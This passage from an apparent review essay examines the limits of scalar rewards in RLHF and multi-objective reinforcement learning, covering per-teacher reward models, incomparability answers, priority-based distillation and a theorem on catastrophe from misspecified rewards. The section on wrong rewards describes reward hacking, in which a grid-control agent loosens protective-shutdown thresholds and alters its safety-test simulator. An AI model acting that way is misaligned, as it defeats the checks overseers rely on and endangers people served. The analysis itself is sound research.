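|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 6 |
| Safe but unhelpful | 4 |
| Unsafe | 0 |

The scores rank the responses correctly, and 98% of raters prefer the safe but unhelpful response to the unsafe one. But suppose the language model can give an answer that has a probability p of being unsafe and is otherwise helpful. Its expected score is 6(1 − p), which is higher than the safe but unhelpful response's score of 4 whenever p is below a third. Training therefore favours an answer with a 30% chance of being unsafe over an unhelpful one that is certain to be safe.

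Nobody asked the raters about gambles, so they never approved that one. The figure of one third comes from how consistently they chose between single responses. If they had rejected the unsafe response every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the gap actually learned would depend on details such as when training stopped.

### Learning one reward per teacher

One way to preserve disagreement is to keep each person's feedback separate. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a Bradley-Terry reward model for each teacher, using only that teacher's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. It then trains a set of policies, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards, and each person can pick the policy that suits them best.

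The main experiments used four simulated tasks, each with two scripted teachers whose feedback favored different behavior. In two of the tasks, one teacher's feedback favored a robot running fast and the other's favored a slow gait that saved energy. Agents trained on a single reward model for all the feedback, or on the average of the two learned rewards, made almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards.

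The comparison with PbMORL, which learns a vector of rewards from pooled feedback, was closer. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million and PbMORL's was 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other.

By default, each teacher answered 3,900 queries, though 260 were enough for adequate policies on one task. The method still worked when 15% of the answers were wrong. In a small test with people, two of the authors acted as teachers and each labelled 200 pairs in under half an hour. The resulting policy balanced their two preferences, but they knew the task and the method, so the test shows only that learning from real people is feasible.

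LEMUR does better than the single-policy methods partly because Adikari and colleagues score each teacher's result by the return of whichever policy in the set suits them best, and no single policy can be both fast and slow. Each policy in the set still maximises a weighted sum, so LEMUR's main method offers people a choice of trade-offs but doesn't express any ranking that a scalar reward cannot.

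### Letting people decline to choose

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an expert who compares two trajectories answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" is for cases where each trajectory is better on a different objective. Allowing this answer means giving up the completeness axiom discussed earlier.

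Their model generalises Bradley-Terry to several objectives. The score for "first is better" is half the sum of the trajectory's advantages over all objectives, and "second is better" gets the same number with its sign reversed. "Equally good" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the advantages, as measured by their standard deviation. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. With two objectives and one choice of constants, the model gives:

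| First trajectory's advantages | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 93.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| (4, −4) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 92.0% |
| (0, 0) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with equal weights would predict 50% for both of the last two rows. The extra answer distinguishes a conflict from a tie.

Fitting is also harder with two or more objectives. Bradley-Terry fitting is a convex problem when the reward is linear in known features, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit will reach the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with sensible answers in extreme cases keeps the problem convex once there are two or more objectives. The table shows why, since "incomparable" is likely at (4, −4) and at its mirror image (−4, 4) but unlikely halfway between them at (0, 0). An algorithm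 may therefore get stuck on the wrong side.

Their guarantees assume that each objective is a linear function of known features and that the number of objectives is known. If the algorithm finds the best possible fit, the bound on the error in predicted answers halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. If it finds only a local best fit, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a procedure that avoids this term for two objectives, but the problem is open for three or more.

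A model can predict people's answers correctly without identifying their rewards. With two objectives, unlimited data identify the rewards except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three, infinitely many sets of rewards predict the same answers. For example, advantages of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both. The best policy for the sum of the objectives can still be recovered, but guarantees for other trade-offs weaken with three objectives and disappear with more.

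### Priorities in training language models

Most multi-objective training of language models still uses weighted sums, including the objective in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) instead rank objectives by priority in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*. They first train specialist models, for example one for correct, well-reasoned mathematics and one for short answers. A student model with about 30 billion parameters then writes its own solutions. The method checks each solution for correctness, then reasoning quality, then conciseness, and trains the student to imitate the specialist for the first check the solution fails. It also removes the parts of a specialist's corrections that conflict with a higher-priority specialist.

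They tested the models on three sets of competition problems:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.711 |
| Equal weights on the three rewards | 0.559 |
| Weights of 25, 1 and 1, with correctness first | 0.700 |
| Priorities, two specialists | 0.745 |

When the objectives had equal weights, the model shortened its average solution from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 but got more answers wrong. When the objectives were prioritized, it became more accurate and still achieved 47% of the conciseness specialist's gain.

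These results don't show that a scalar reward was the obstacle. Jang and colleagues also trained a model on a scalar reward that counts reasoning quality and conciseness only when the answer is correct. That model achieved 70% of the best specialist's accuracy gain, and its accuracy of about 0.734 is within two standard errors of the priority method's. The training also differed, since the priority method learned from specialists while the others learned by RL. Assigning specialists to solutions at random is a better test of the priorities, and doing so cut the share of the accuracy gain from 95% to 30%. Jang and colleagues call their method a local heuristic and do not claim that it finds the best policy under a lexicographic rule.

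People can also make mistakes when they turn a priority into a formula. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to propose research ideas, which a judge model scores on five primary and four secondary criteria. The paper calls its reward lexicographic, but the printed formula counts all nine criteria until an idea meets four primary ones, and then counts only the primary ones. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore earns 7. Meeting a fourth primary criterion lowers its reward to 4, and an idea that meets all nine earns only 5.

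A correct scalar version is easy to write, since giving five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would always put the primary ones first. The model still improved on most criteria, perhaps because the flaw rarely affected it. Even after revision, its ideas met only about 3.2 of the five primary criteria on average. A more capable model would more often reach the point where the reward falls.

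### Inexpressible goals and wrong rewards

An agent can therefore misbehave because no reward in the chosen format expresses the goal, or because a suitable reward exists but the designer wrote or learned a different one. Discussions of scalar reward often merge these two failures. For example, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that combining several moral considerations into one number can hide trade-offs and encourage agents to game the reward. Hidden trade-offs are a problem with the format, but agents can game a reward in any format, because a mistake in one of five rewards is as easy to exploit as a mistake in a single reward.

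*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates the problem of wrong rewards from expressivity by assuming that one number per outcome captures the designer's true preferences exactly. A very capable agent maximises a different reward, built from limited information about the true one. Results count as catastrophic if they fall below a threshold between what an untrained agent achieves and what a capable agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary reward. The capable agent does worse because it can do more harm. An untrained robot just falls over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

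Avoiding catastrophe provably requires at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of maximising an arbitrary reward, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary reward gives 0.001 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits. The designer therefore needs at least about 4 billion bits, and a person's choice between two responses provides at most one.

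The number is so large because the reward has to identify more than one safe outcome. The first choice will probably be unattainable, so the reward also has to identify a safe second choice, a third and so on.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences are far more regular. For example, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, but they leave more realistic generalisation to future work. The theorem also covers only a reward that stays fixed while the agent optimises it without limit. Marklund and colleagues show that a reward containing very little information can still be useful if the agent stays close enough to safe default behaviour, and suggest updating the reward as people see what the agent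 does.

Adding more rewards does not correct a misspecified one. In one of their examples, an agent running an electricity grid's software earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by altering the simulator. Separate rewards for outages and tests would not prevent this, because neither would penalize the tampering. Splitting the same comparisons among several reward models also adds no information about what people want. If an inner combination then turns the rewards into one score per outcome, the theorem still applies.

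Wrong rewards probably explain more of the misbehaviour seen so far than limits on what the reward format can express. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can typically fix known cases of reward hacking by changing the objective, which suggests that the original format was adequate. The results of Jang and colleagues fit this pattern. Equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.152. Changing the weights to 25, 1 and 1 recovered 0.141 of that (93%), and the reward was still a weighted sum.

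Inexpressible goals matter more when the objective concerns chances or fairness, or when people's preferences conflict. For example, no scalar reward can express the customs office's minimum search probability. The two failures can also occur together, because a designer with an inexpressible goal has to use an approximate reward, and a capable agent may exploit the difference between the reward and the goal. Vamplew and colleagues' case for a floor on safety is strongest in this situation, if the safety reward measures the right thing.

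### Richer objectives need different judgements

Richer objectives take more data to learn. Drago and colleagues' identification result requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between trajectories when there are k features, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward needs k. With 100 features, that is 5,050 instead of 100. LEMUR needs a separate set of comparisons from every teacher.

The questions put to raters also have to change. Suppose raters split evenly between two responses. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each one. One comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases, but asking each rater twice could, because indifferent raters would repeat their first answer only half the time, while committed ones would almost always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, either two comparisons per rater or questions that ask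 for the best of three responses are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly states that separate pairwise choices cannot identify different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

Even complete knowledge of everyone's preferences doesn't determine how to combine them, so someone has to choose a rule. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives every rater a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Adding the utilities makes the responses equal, but multiplying them favours the first (by 4 to 3 with two raters).

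Learning an outer combination from people would require judgements about probabilities. Inspectors at the customs office could compare any number of individual lorries, searched and unsearched, without revealing that they wanted at least half of all lorries searched. To reveal that, they would have to compare search policies, such as one that searches 40% of lorries and one that searches 60%. Raters who see one response at a time cannot make such comparisons.
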